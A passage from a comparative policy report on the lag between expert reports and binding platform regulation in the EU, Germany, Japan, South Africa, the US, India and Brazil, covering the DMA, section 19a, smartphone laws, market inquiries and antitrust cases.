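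Cloud computing was easier to bring in because it has been a DMA category from the beginning. The Commission had still designated no cloud provider by the time of the review, which disappointed many respondents, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*. The thresholds count users in a way that suits consumer platforms better than cloud services, so in November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers anyway. It designated both on 8 December 2026, in the first cloud decisions under the DMA (European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026)). They have six months to comply, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026), so the deadline is in early June 2027.

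The obligations may still need adjusting, since legislators wrote most of them with app stores, search and social media in mind. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission may make "targeted changes" for cloud services through a delegated act, which lets it update details without a new law. That power gives the DMA some of the flexibility that the CMA wanted from a permanent regulator. In the UK, the same two cloud companies are still in a voluntary process.

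### Germany's commission and section 19a

Germany's Competition Law 4.0 commission held six meetings and made 22 recommendations. Its proposed EU regulation would have applied only to dominant platforms that connect businesses with consumers and exceed a minimum size. Besides the limit on self-preferencing, it would have required these platforms to let users transfer their data in real time. According to Schallbruch and colleagues, only a majority of the members backed the regulation, whereas most other recommendations had general support. The German government wanted the advice partly to prepare for its presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2020, and the European Commission proposed the DMA in the last weeks of that presidency.

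Meanwhile, Germany wrote its own platform law. Parliament completed the tenth amendment to the German competition act on 18 January 2021, just over 16 months after the report. The amendment's main innovation was section 19a, which gives the Bundeskartellamt, the federal cartel office, a special procedure for large platforms.

*Digital Platforms and the New 19a Tool in the German Competition Act* (Franck and Peitz, 2021) describes the procedure's two steps. First, the cartel office decides whether a firm is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the firm's financial resources, data, gatekeeper position, activities in related markets and any dominance, but it doesn't have to prove that the firm dominates a particular market. The designation lasts five years.

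Second, the office can prohibit seven types of conduct, including self-preferencing, obstructing other firms' sales, using data to raise barriers to entry, and making it difficult for users to move their data. A designated firm has to change a practice only after the office prohibits it. The firm can defend the conduct as objectively justified, but it has to prove this. Appeals go only to the Federal Court of Justice, whereas appeals against the cartel office's ordinary decisions pass through two levels of court.

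Suppose the office suspects a designated firm of ranking its own products above those of other sellers. Under the ordinary law on abuse, the office would have to define the market, show that the firm dominates it and weigh the effects of the ranking. Under section 19a, the office can presume that this type of conduct is harmful, and the firm has to explain why its conduct isn't.

### Why Germany legislated faster

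The EU's ECN+ directive, which strengthened national competition authorities, required every member state to change its law by 4 February 2021, so Germany had to amend its competition act anyway. German legislators finished about two weeks before the deadline. Ministers could include the platform rules in the same bill, so unlike their UK counterparts, they didn't have to compete for separate parliamentary time.

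Lawyers disagreed about which part of the bill was driving the reform. Competition Policy International (2019) said that the directive had triggered the reform and that implementing it took up the largest part of the draft. WilmerHale's *New antitrust rules for the digital economy* (2020) described a new framework for digital markets as the main aim. Both can be right, since the directive set the deadline and the government used it to pass a more ambitious reform.

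The institutional design also saved time. The cartel office already existed, with staff who had investigated Facebook and Amazon, so the law didn't need to create a regulator. Its central provision was a single section of an existing act, and a national parliament could pass it without negotiating with 26 other governments. Even so, the bill was later than planned. In November 2019 the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) expected the rules to take effect in 2020.

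### The second wait

The cartel office made its first designation, of Google, on 30 December 2021, more than 11 months after the law passed. Meta and Amazon followed in 2022, Apple in 2023 and Microsoft in 2024. By mid-2022 the office had not prohibited anything under section 19a. Bauermeister (2022), in *Section 19a GWB as the German 'Lex GAFA'*, asked whether the law was a model for others or a "superfluous national solo run" with the DMA about to arrive.

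The first binding result came in October 2023, when the cartel office accepted Google's commitments to give users more control over how it combined their data across different services. The commitments covered more than 25 services that the Commission had not designated under the DMA, so they added to the European rules. They are also stronger than those the CMA accepted from Apple and Google in 2026, because the cartel office can fine Google for breaking them.

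The office did not impose a rule until 5 February 2026, when it prohibited Amazon from controlling the prices of independent sellers on its German marketplace. This was apparently the office's first prohibition under section 19a. Amazon had removed offers that it considered too expensive, or kept them out of the "Buy Box", the prominent button through which most customers buy. The office feared that Amazon could control the price level on its marketplace and, according to Jones Day's *German competition authority fines Amazon for allegedly influencing prices of third-party sellers* (2026), that sellers would have to accept prices below their costs. The office also ordered Amazon to surrender about €59 million in gains from the practice, according to Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*.

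| Event under section 19a | Date | Months after the German report |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 18 January 2021 | 16 |
| First designation | 30 December 2021 | 28 |
| First binding commitments | 5 October 2023 | 49 |
| First prohibition | 5 February 2026 | 77 |

The strict definition of a binding rule excludes commitments, so the lag to the first obligation under section 19a is 77 months. But the cartel office can punish a breach of Google's commitments, so 49 months is arguably a fairer measure of the lag until the law first constrained a platform. The Amazon decision was also the first enforcement of section 19a, although the office found that the conduct also broke the ordinary rules on abuse and might have reached the same result without section 19a.

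The 77-month figure is also provisional. Amazon said it would appeal and keep running its store as usual in the meantime, according to the trade publication Retail Insight Network. Its argument is worth considering, because hiding expensive offers may help shoppers in the short term, even if it weakens competition between retailers.

Germany passed its law 18 months before the EU but issued its first prohibition 23 months after the DMA's conduct obligations began to apply. Most of this reversal is due to how the two laws work. A DMA gatekeeper has six months to comply with all the conduct obligations, and the Commission can punish it if it doesn't. The German office has to choose a practice, investigate it, hear the firm's justification and issue a decision before the firm has any duty to stop. In the Amazon case, the prohibition came almost 39 months after the office announced that it was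 using section 19a.

Litigation probably slowed the process too. Amazon challenged its designation, and the Federal Court of Justice confirmed the designation only in April 2024, 21 months after the cartel office's decision, according to the Bundeskartellamt. Without the direct route to that court, the challenge could easily have taken longer. The DMA also gave the office less reason to hurry, because the Commission was already dealing with some of the most important conduct by the same firms.

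### How much did the reports matter?

The advisers' report helped make stricter treatment of platforms respectable among competition specialists, but it had little influence on what the DMA contains. The Commission took many of the obligations from its own cases and those of national authorities. It already knew from the Google investigations how long case-by-case enforcement took, and other experts were recommending ex ante rules more directly. Without the advisers' report, the EU would probably have passed a similar law at about the same time.

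The German commission has a better claim to have influenced the DMA, which contains both the ban on self-preferencing and the real-time data portability that it asked for. The German government also had a good opportunity to promote these ideas during its presidency of the EU Council. But the German commission wanted ordinary competition procedures and a defence for justified conduct, and the DMA includes neither. There is also little direct evidence that the European Commission followed its advice. The DMA was enacted 34 months after the German commission's report, the first conduct obligations applied after 54 months, and the first fines came after 67.

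Opinions differ more about the report's influence on section 19a. Franck and Peitz write that it "laid the groundwork" for the German reform. Hausfeld's *Digital upgrade of German Antitrust Law* partly credits the 2019 reports as a group, including those from the UK, the EU and Australia, and treats the government's January 2020 draft as the point where their ideas turned into legislation.

The dates make it unlikely that the commission's report had a strong direct effect on the bill. A full draft, dated 7 October 2019, circulated soon afterwards (Simmons & Simmons' *10th Amendment of the German Act against Restraints of Competition*). Officials can't have drafted a reform of that size from scratch in the four weeks between the report and that date. The ministry had set up the commission, so it could have seen the commission's thinking before publication. But the commission's mandate was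 EU law, and it asked only for a study of the problem at the centre of section 19a, firms that extend their power from one market to another.

Earlier German work is a more likely source for much of the reform. Germany had already added network effects and other platform features to the legal test for market power in 2017. The 2018 study for the economics ministry, which Schweitzer co-wrote with Justus Haucap, Wolfgang Kerber and Robert Welker, dealt directly with the German law on abuse of market power. Schweitzer also worked on the EU report and the German commission, so an idea that appears in all three is hard to credit to any one of them.

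The EU advisers recommended one such idea, the reversed burden of proof, in April 2019, and it became the central feature of Germany's section 19a. The DMA went further and removed most of the argument about effects. On the strict count, the German commission therefore succeeded through an EU law. The EU advisers succeeded only on the loose count, because the DMA includes the stronger data portability they wanted, but the Parliament and Council never wrote the advisers' main proposal into the EU's rule on abuse of dominance.

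## Japan and South Africa: a narrow statute and an inquiry that can order changes itself

Japan turned a report on smartphones into law in 12 months, far faster than the EU or the UK, by regulating only four kinds of software. South Africa's Competition Commission can order firms to change their conduct at the end of an inquiry, without a new law. It first did this to online platforms in July 2023, about 26 months after it began to study them. Much of the delay came before the report, during months of bargaining over remedies, rather than after it as in other countries.

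### Japan's first, lighter law

Japan started with disclosure rules. In October 2019 the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the competition authority, reported on how online marketplaces and app stores treated the businesses that sold through them. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a transparency act about seven months later, on 27 May 2020. The government had been working on platform rules since 2018, so the JFTC's report was only one influence on the act. In April 2021 the economy ministry designated the marketplaces of Amazon, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan and the app stores of Apple and Google under the act.

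Under the 2020 act, a designated platform must publish its terms, tell businesses about changes in advance, handle their complaints and report to the ministry every year. The ministry publishes an assessment of each platform and can order a platform to disclose what it has left out. But the act bans almost nothing that a platform might do to its sellers. Apple could still charge a 30% commission and forbid other payment systems, as long as it disclosed these terms.

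Ordinary competition law achieved little more. The JFTC investigated Apple's app store rules for almost five years from October 2016, then closed the case when Apple promised to let apps for reading, music and video link to their own websites. *Japan's smartphone law*, an academic's summary of the later act, gives slow enforcement of this kind as one reason for the act.

### The smartphone act

The second attempt came from the Headquarters for Digital Market Competition, a body under the cabinet, which published its final report on mobile ecosystems on 16 June 2023. The headquarters then prepared a bill with the JFTC, according to Clifford Chance's *New Japanese ex ante regulations on mobile software* (2024).

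| Date | Step | Months since report |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2023 | Final report | – |
| 12 June 2024 | Diet passes the act | 12 |
| December 2024 | Government issues detailed rules | 18 |
| March 2025 | JFTC designates Apple, its subsidiary iTunes K.K. and Google | 21 |
| 29 July 2025 | JFTC completes its guidelines | 25 |
| 18 December 2025 | Conduct obligations apply | 30 |

In Japan, the stages after enactment took 18 months, only slightly less than in the EU. Japan was faster mainly before enactment, a period that lasted 39 months in the EU and 62 in the UK. This was partly because Japan started later and could borrow from a finished European law, and partly because its act affects only two corporate groups, both foreign.

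The act covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines on smartphones. It leaves out voice assistants and wearable devices, which the headquarters had also studied in 2022, and social networks, online marketplaces and cloud computing, which the EU's DMA covers. Most of this narrowing seems to have happened when the government chose its subject, before the Diet saw a bill.

Apple and Google have to:

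- admit rival app stores and payment systems, and let developers send users to their own websites to pay;
- give other firms' apps fair access to the functions of the phone;
- stop favouring their own apps and services over those of rivals;
- offer users a choice of browser and search engine.

Apple and Google must also report on their compliance every year and build internal firewalls so that teams developing competing products can't see developers' sensitive data, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Japan orders Apple and Google to open payment systems*. For the most serious breaches, the JFTC can impose a surcharge of 20% of the relevant sales in Japan.

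The act is less strict than the DMA in two ways. Apple must accept rival app stores but doesn't have to let people install apps directly from a website. A platform can also justify some restrictions on grounds of security, privacy or child protection if a milder measure wouldn't work.

Apple and Google changed their terms on the day the obligations began. In *Complying with Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act*, Google promised choice screens for search engines and browsers on Android phones, and in Chrome on iPhones. Both firms still charge developers when a user pays elsewhere, which limits what developers gain from the new payment options. Apple charges up to 15% and Google up to 20%, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Fully Enforces Law to Regulate Major IT Firms* (2025).

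*Starting Up the Competition*, from the US think tank CSIS, puts the previous normal commission at between 15% and 30%. On a ¥1,000 purchase, a developer paying Apple the top rate would save at least ¥150, minus the cost of processing the payment. A small developer already on the 15% rate would save much less, if anything. CSIS says the act is "already reshaping market behavior". It has changed the platforms' terms, but fees this high will limit how many developers find it worthwhile to leave.

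The timing of the act also protected it from American trade pressure. Wolters Kluwer's *Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines* says US trade talks partly derailed similar plans in South Korea, but calls Japan's reform "unstoppable". The Diet had passed the act seven months before President Trump returned to office. That left officials to work out the details, such as revising the guidelines after 105 public comments (MLex, *Japan finalizes rules for smartphone-software competition law, effective Dec. 18*, 2025). Stopping that process would have required a much more visible decision by ministers than delaying a bill.

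### How South African inquiries gained binding powers

Until South Africa amended its Competition Act in 2018, a market inquiry there could only end in recommendations. The amended act requires the Competition Commission to remedy, mitigate or prevent any "adverse effect on competition" it finds. *Enforcing competition law in digital markets and ecosystems* (Competition Commission of South Africa, 2024) explains the procedure. The commission doesn't have to show that a firm broke the law, and the test is easier to meet than the one in ordinary competition cases. It must also consider the effect on small businesses and on those owned by "historically disadvantaged persons", mainly people whom apartheid excluded from the economy.

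The commission must choose reasonable and practicable remedies, considering how serious the problem is and how the remedy would affect competition. A firm can appeal to the Competition Tribunal, a specialist court, but then carries the burden of proof.

Only the tribunal, not the commission, can order a firm to sell a business or a shareholding. In January 2025, after an inquiry into fresh produce, the commission told an investment company to sell its stake in one of two dominant firms within six months. The company went to court that April, and almost a year later the Competition Appeal Court ruled that the commission had bypassed the tribunal, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *South African court sets 'clear limits' on competition watchdog's divestiture powers*.

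### What the commission ordered platforms to do

The online intermediation platforms inquiry was the first to use the new power, according to *Competition Law and Policy Approaches Towards Digital Platforms and Ecosystems*, a presentation by one of the commission's economists (Govinda, 2024). It covered general search and five kinds of platform that connect businesses with consumers. The leading firms it identified included South African companies, such as the online retailer Takealot and the property site Property24, as well as American technology companies.

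| Firm | Main orders of July 2023 | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Show smaller South African platforms in a free display, add a local filter, and give R180 million in advertising credits and R150 million in training and other support | Accepted |
| Google Play | Let apps direct users to pay on their own websites, and promote South African apps | Accepted |
| Apple App Store | The same | Appealed |
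| Booking.com | Let hotels charge less elsewhere, and fund programmes for black-owned businesses | Appealed |
| Takealot | Separate its own retail business from its marketplace, and let sellers charge less on their own sites | Accepted |
| Uber Eats | Offer independent restaurants a range of commission rates, and tell customers that it charges restaurants commission | Appealed |
| Mr D Food | Give independent restaurants rebates and advertising credits, and tell customers about its commission | Accepted |
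| Property24 | End multi-year contracts, and let estate agents send listings to rival sites free of charge | Accepted |
| Private Property | Stop charging for incoming listings, and let agents send listings to rival sites free of charge | Appealed |
| AutoTrader and Cars.co.za | Cut fees for small car dealers by more than half | Accepted |
| National restaurant chains | Let franchisees choose their own delivery platforms | Famous Brands appealed |

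Some of these orders are demanding. Takealot's retail staff are no longer allowed to see the data of the sellers they compete with, and Takealot can't unilaterally reserve popular brands for itself. The commission also told Google and Apple to let apps direct users to other ways to pay, almost three years before the UK's CMA proposed a similar rule.

Other remedies look more like industrial policy than competition policy. Advertising credits help a small travel site appear in Google's results, but once they run out the site must buy adverts to stay there. The free display is probably worth more, because Google shows the platform whether or not it can afford to advertise.

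For self-preferencing by Google Search, the commission relied on European law. Govinda says Google will make the same changes in South Africa as it makes under the DMA. The commission therefore did not have to design its own technical remedy, but South Africa had to wait for the slower European process, because Google's DMA obligations began only in March 2024, seven months after the South African report.

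### Appeals and settlements

The five appellants were Apple, Booking.com, Uber Eats, Private Property and Famous Brands, the owner of restaurant chains such as Steers and Wimpy. The Sunday Times' *Competition body roasted over food ruling* (2024) describes some of their arguments. Uber said that the order on commission rates was too vague to follow and that the commission had no reliable evidence of harm. Famous Brands said that the commission hadn't found a single case in which it refused a franchisee's request to use a delivery platform. Private Property objected that it was much smaller than Property24 and that some of the orders were too broad.

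Uber's complaint that the order was vague is hard to reconcile with the commission's account that it describes a fee structure Uber Eats was already testing. Famous Brands had a better point, because if it had never refused a franchisee's request, the commission's order would change little. But franchisees may not have asked because they expected head office to refuse.

By April 2024, more than eight months after the report, the tribunal hadn't set a date to hear any of the appeals. The commission preferred to negotiate. According to Daily Maverick's *Toeing the line* (2024), Booking.com settled on 13 August 2024, agreeing to remove the price restrictions from all its South African contracts and to support black-owned businesses. The company seems to have given up its main objections, so the appeal delayed the rule by a year without weakening it.

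The commission told a UN meeting in July 2024 that most of the appellants had agreed to settle, but when Booking.com signed six weeks later, the commission said only that it hoped the other four would do the same. Its claims about compliance also need caution. In July it said that five of the twelve leading platforms were implementing its orders, whereas Govinda had listed eight platforms as accepting them a month earlier. Accepting an order is not the same as carrying it out, and the commission has an interest in describing its first binding inquiry as a success. Burger-Smidt writes in *South Africa's Digital Markets Regime Has Arrived* that the commission was still monitoring compliance in 2026.

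### The media inquiry

The commission opened a second inquiry on 17 October 2023 into how search engines, social media and AI services affect the news media. Its provisional report of 24 February 2025 was much tougher than the final report of 13 November.

| Issue | Provisional report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by Google | R300–500 million a year for three to five years | R688 million in total over five years |
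| Levy on large platforms | 5–10% if they didn't cooperate | Dropped |
| Social media ranking | Platforms stop demoting posts with links to news | Dropped |

The final payment of about US$40 million comes to R138 million a year, less than half the lowest annual figure in the provisional report. Markovitz (2025) points out in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* that it includes R38 million a year for three years that Google had already committed to a fund for small and community media. Without that money, the package is worth R574 million.

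The commission had estimated that Google gained R800–900 million a year from news and that the South African media lost R300–500 million, according to the Mail & Guardian. Google disputed this in *A sustainable future for South African news requires innovation and collaboration*, saying it had earned less than R19 million in 2023 from adverts shown next to news searches, while sending publishers traffic worth R350 million. Google's figure is too narrow, because news also gives people a reason to use Google for searches that do carry adverts. But that indirect benefit is very hard to measure, so Google could have attacked the commission's estimate at length before the tribunal.

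The final report did include some firm obligations. Google must apply the EU's rules on transparency and self-preferencing in advertising technology to South Africa. If the EU or the US forces structural changes on Google's advertising technology business, Google must extend them to South Africa within six months. AI companies must give publishers the same controls as in the EU, including a way to block the use of their content for training and summaries, but AI companies don't have to pay for the content they use.

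Meta, Microsoft and TikTok also agreed to remedies. X, formerly Twitter, stayed out of the final negotiations, and the commission imposed one on it.

Observers disagree about how enforceable the results are. Markovitz says the Google settlement is fully enforceable, because Google must file sworn statements on compliance and the commission can take a breach to the tribunal. Daily Maverick was less sure, because an official question-and-answer sheet on enforcing the remedies included the line "recommendations are not enforceable". That line probably applies to the commission's advice to government, such as its request that ministers let publishers bargain collectively. But it was a poor answer to a question about orders, and it left publishers unsure which parts of the report they could rely on.

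### What order-making power does to the lag

In principle, the South African inquiry's power to order changes removes the lag between report and rule, because the report contains the orders. A fairer measure of speed also counts the time before publication. The dates come from the Competition Commission of South Africa's official notices, *Publication of the Final Report and Decision of the Online Intermediation Platforms* (2023) and *Publication of the Final Report and Decision of the Media and Digital* (2025).

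| Stage | Online platforms inquiry | Media inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to provisional report | 13.8 months | 16.2 months |
| Provisional to final report | 12.6 months | 8.7 months |
| Launch to final report and orders | 26.4 months | 24.9 months |

Even by this measure, South Africa was fast. The EU took about six years from appointing its special advisers to the first DMA conduct obligations, and the UK took more than seven and a half years from appointing the Furman panel to its first conduct requirement. Japan took more than three and a half years from its April 2022 interim report. In 2020 the UK's CMA decided not to open a market investigation, which would normally have taken about as long as the South African inquiries did.

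Appeals reduce the speed advantage but don't eliminate it. Booking.com settled almost 39 months after the inquiry's launch, which is still much faster than in the EU or the UK. The shorter figure applies to Google and Takealot, which didn't appeal.

The comparison favours South Africa because it leaves out the time needed to create the power to order changes. Parliament had already passed the amendments when the commission opened the inquiry. A government whose competition authority lacks this power would have to legislate first, which might take as long as passing a platform statute. But it would need to legislate only once, and the authority could then use the power in one market after another. South Africa started its second inquiry less than three months after finishing the first.

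### Whether the commission softened its remedies

An authority that issues its own orders must also defend them, so it has a reason to choose remedies that firms will accept. Govinda says the commission spent months negotiating over online platforms to "reach agreement and limit appeals". In its provisional report of July 2022, the commission proposed reserving the top of Google's results page for unpaid results. The final orders left the paid results where they were and instead gave small platforms a free display and advertising credits. Google accepted the orders without appealing.

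Markovitz, whose think tank belonged to an alliance that made submissions to the media inquiry, thinks an order to change social media rankings would have led to "almost certain litigation". Publishers were short of money and might have had to wait years for a larger payment. Google knew this, which must have helped it in the negotiations.

The levy is weaker evidence, because the commission could not have imposed a tax itself. Markovitz attributes the levy's disappearance to American threats of retaliation and to constraints at South Africa's Treasury. Ministers would have faced both problems even if the commission had not had to defend an order. Australia's government faced similar threats over its news charge but went ahead.

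The commission still ordered Takealot to separate its businesses, and it held to its demands on Booking.com through a year of litigation. Those orders dealt with specific conduct inside South Africa. The commission conceded most where a remedy would have required a global company to redesign its service for one fairly small market, or where the size of a payment depended on a disputed estimate. A legislature could have insisted on more, but it would have needed time to pass a bill and a willingness to risk a dispute with Washington.

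## The United States, India and Brazil: reports followed by bills

A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, a committee set up by the Indian government and Brazil's finance ministry all recommended new rules for large platforms. Each report led to at least one bill, but none of the central proposals was law by early December 2026. Brazil has come closest, since its lower house passed a bill on 3 December. A US court has imposed on Google some of the obligations that Congress did not enact.

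| Report | Published | Months to December 2026 | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| House antitrust report, US | 6 October 2020 | 74 | Committee approval |
| Digital competition law committee, India | 12 March 2024 | 33 | Draft bill |
| Finance ministry report, Brazil | October 2024 | 26 | Passage by the lower house |

These cases are censored because binding rules have not yet followed but still could, so they are neither failures nor missing data. The UK had not bound any platform 74 months after the Furman review either, but it did so 13 months later. The American lag is already longer than the 59 months the EU took to reach its first conduct obligations. Brazil's 26 months are much less informative, since even Japan needed 30.

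However, elapsed time doesn't show how likely a case is to end in binding rules. Brazil has a bill moving through its legislature, while India's government has gone back to studying the problem.

### What the House subcommittee found and proposed

The House antitrust subcommittee began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in June 2019 and published its 449-page report 16 months later, according to Clifford Chance's *U.S. House Report on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020). The subcommittee held seven hearings, obtained nearly 1.3 million internal documents and interviewed more than 240 people, according to the blog post *Big Tech and US Competition Policy* (2020). The documents included 2012 emails in which Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram partly to remove a competitor.

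The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) went further than the Furman panel, which had preferred targeted rules to breaking companies up. Its main proposals were to:

- separate a dominant platform from businesses that compete with the firms depending on it;
- ban platforms from favouring their own products or discriminating among the businesses that use them;
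- require interoperability and data portability;
- presume that a dominant platform's acquisitions are unlawful unless it proves otherwise;
- let news publishers bargain with platforms collectively;
- strengthen general competition law and give the enforcement agencies more money.

The investigation was bipartisan, but the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Republicans "largely shunned" it, according to Fortune (2020). Ken Buck, a Republican on the subcommittee, agreed with much of the report's diagnosis but rejected its proposal to separate businesses. The full committee adopted the report in April 2021.

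### Bills without a floor vote

The House Judiciary Committee approved six bills that June. Two became law in December 2022, almost 27 months after the report. One raised the government's fee for reviewing the largest mergers from $280,000 to $2.25 million, and the other made it easier for states to keep their competition cases in the courts they choose. Neither regulates how a platform treats its users or rivals.

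The two bills that came closest to becoming law were the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) and the Open App Markets Act. AICOA would have banned the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products and from using sellers' data to compete with those sellers. The Open App Markets Act would have made Apple and Google accept rival app stores and payment systems, much as Japan's smartphone act now does.

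| Date | Step | Months since report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2021 | House committee approves its version of AICOA, 24–20 | 9 |
| 20 January 2022 | Senate committee approves AICOA, 16–6 | 15 |
| 3 February 2022 | Senate committee approves the app store bill, 20–2 | 16 |
| 3 January 2023 | Both bills lapse when Congress ends | 27 |
| June 2023 | Senators reintroduce AICOA | 32 |
| June 2025 | Senators reintroduce the app store bill | 57 |
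| 10 June 2026 | Senators reintroduce AICOA again | 68 |

Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate in 2022. GovInfo's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, an index of the Senate's proceedings that year, lists speeches about AICOA on four days between May and July but no vote.

Limited Senate time is part of the explanation. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, controlled the schedule, and that summer he prioritized a semiconductor subsidy law and a large climate and health law. AICOA also needed 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Amy Klobuchar, its main sponsor, said she had them, but Schumer reportedly disagreed. Limited time can't be the whole explanation, because Schumer didn't schedule a vote in the weeks after the November elections either.

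The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. CCIA's *Senate Reintroduces Outdated Competition Bill* (2026) describes the group's advertising campaign as "8-figure" (at least $10 million) and says it "featured prominently" in the debate. As a lobby group, CCIA has reason to exaggerate its influence, and spending alone doesn't show that any senator changed sides. But the campaign probably made the vote look riskier for senators facing close elections that autumn.

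There is better evidence of a dispute over content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about which posts and apps to allow. In June 2022, four Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz asked Klobuchar to state explicitly that the bill didn't affect these decisions. They feared that its ban on discriminating among business users would let companies sue a platform for removing harmful content. The social network Parler, which Apple and Google removed from their app stores after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, might have used such a rule to fight its removal. An exemption could have lost Republican votes, because some Republicans supported the bill hoping it would limit such removals. The Senate was split 50–50, so the sponsors couldn't lose many votes from either party if the bill was to pass.

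Others objected to the bill on its merits. California's Dianne Feinstein voted for it in committee but complained that it singled out a few companies, most of them in her state. *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason's critique of the latest version, argues that the bill would restrict common practices such as ranking results in ways that users find useful. The concern is fair, since self-preferencing sometimes helps consumers, and the EU's special advisers didn't consider it always unlawful. But the 2022 bill let a platform defend conduct that was necessary to protect privacy or security, so warnings that it would ban every useful integration were overstated.

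The content moderation dispute and the industry campaign together probably did the most to prevent a Senate vote, since the campaign gave doubtful senators more reasons to avoid one. Because no vote was held, nobody can know how many votes supporters lacked.

The 2026 version has six sponsors, including Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and covers Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could enforce it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the sponsors in a letter that their revisions to the bill were significant and mostly for the better (CDT, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December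 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What the courts ordered instead

The Justice Department sued Google over search on 20 October 2020, two weeks after the House report. The department had been investigating since 2019, so the case can't be credited to the report. It brought the case under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against monopolies.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, some 20 times the figure the Furman panel had cited. Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and settled the details that December, about 61 months after the department sued. The main terms last six years:

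- Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or AI assistant.
- It may still pay for default positions, but each deal can last only one year.
- It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on what users search for and click on.
- It must supply those competitors with search results while they build up their own services.

Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He thought AI chatbots had already begun to change the market, which made him more cautious about drastic remedies. His order still covers default deals and click data, and the UK has no rule on either yet. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data-sharing duties during the appeal.

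The department brought a second case, over advertising technology, in January 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, one for the software publishers use to sell advertising space and one for the exchanges where they sell it. The department asked her to order a sale of Google's exchange, while Google offered to change its conduct. At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema was concerned that a sale would take too long, because Google would probably appeal.

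The government can also lose in court. The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Almost five years later, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC because it hadn't shown that the company still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012. An ex ante rule on acquisitions, like the one the House report proposed, would have put the burden of proof on Facebook before the deals went through.

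None of these judgments implements the report's proposals, so the American case remains censored. But a count of new rules alone would overstate how free Google is in the US.

### India: two committees, then another study

India also began with a parliamentary inquiry. In December 2022, parliament's finance committee identified ten harmful practices by large technology firms and recommended a digital competition act with ex ante rules. In February 2023, the government set up the Committee on Digital Competition Law under Manoj Govil, the top official in the corporate affairs ministry, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Introduce Digital Competition Bill in Next Fiscal*. The new committee's report, published on 12 March 2024, included a complete draft bill, which should have made legislating faster.

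The draft resembled the EU's Digital Markets Act. It would have applied to "systemically significant digital enterprises", defined as firms that met a financial test and had at least 10 million end users or 10,000 business users in India. The Competition Commission of India could also have designated smaller firms with a significant presence, according to the think tank PRS Legislative Research. The commission would then have written detailed regulations, so passing the bill would not by itself have created the full set of obligations.

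Bhandari (2025), in *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, argues that many of the practices the draft bill covered can also help competition and should be judged case by case. Tying is one example, since a phone is more useful if it comes with a working browser. India's Ministry of Corporate Affairs, in an August 2025 answer to parliament titled *Digital Competition Bill*, reported that firms and other respondents also objected to the numerical thresholds and the limits on using data.

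Accounts of the draft's fate conflict. Moneycontrol's *Centre mulling to drop ‘ex-ante’ regulations from revised Digital Competition Bill* (2025) reports that the government withdrew the draft in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. But in July 2025 the ministry told parliament that it was still examining the comments. The ministry may have dropped that version without giving up on a law.

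In 2025, India's Ministry of Corporate Affairs said it needed market studies before it could consider ex ante rules, because other countries had only just begun to apply theirs (*Current Status of the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, 2025). This argument was reasonable in March 2024, when the EU's conduct obligations began. It was weaker by November 2025, when the ministry launched a study of the thresholds and the list of services (Patel, *Betting on Digital Competition Bill, Indian ministry launches study to test scope*, 2025). By then, two committees had already considered the subject, and officials could look at 20 months of European experience.

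In July 2026, the competition commission was planning another study of digital companies, according to Surabhi's *CCI may consider market study on digital economy* (2026). A month later, CCIA's *India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026) described the ministry as "advancing a revised version" of the bill. CCIA opposes such laws and has a reason to make this one sound imminent, and the government doesn't seem to have introduced a bill since. Moneycontrol's sources said in 2025 that ministers might drop the ex ante rules. If they did, the bill would not carry out the committee's central proposal even if it passed.

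American trade pressure may now be another obstacle. In February 2026 India and the US agreed in a joint statement to tackle burdensome practices in digital trade, though the statement didn't name the bill. But if Moneycontrol's date is right, the government withdrew the draft four months before President Trump returned to office, so domestic and industry opposition better explains the original delay.

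While its government has debated a new law, India, like the US, has relied on existing competition law. In October 2022 the commission fined Google about $160 million over its terms for Android and ordered it to change them. After the Supreme Court declined to suspend the order, Google announced in January 2023 that Indian users would be able to choose their default search engine.

### Brazil: passage at a price

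Brazil's finance ministry published its report in October 2024, after a consultation that drew about 300 contributions from 72 participants. It recommended giving new powers to CADE, the existing competition authority, as Germany had done with its cartel office.

| Date | Step | Months since report |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Government sends bill to the Chamber of Deputies | 11 |
| 18 March 2026 | Chamber adopts an urgent procedure | 17 |
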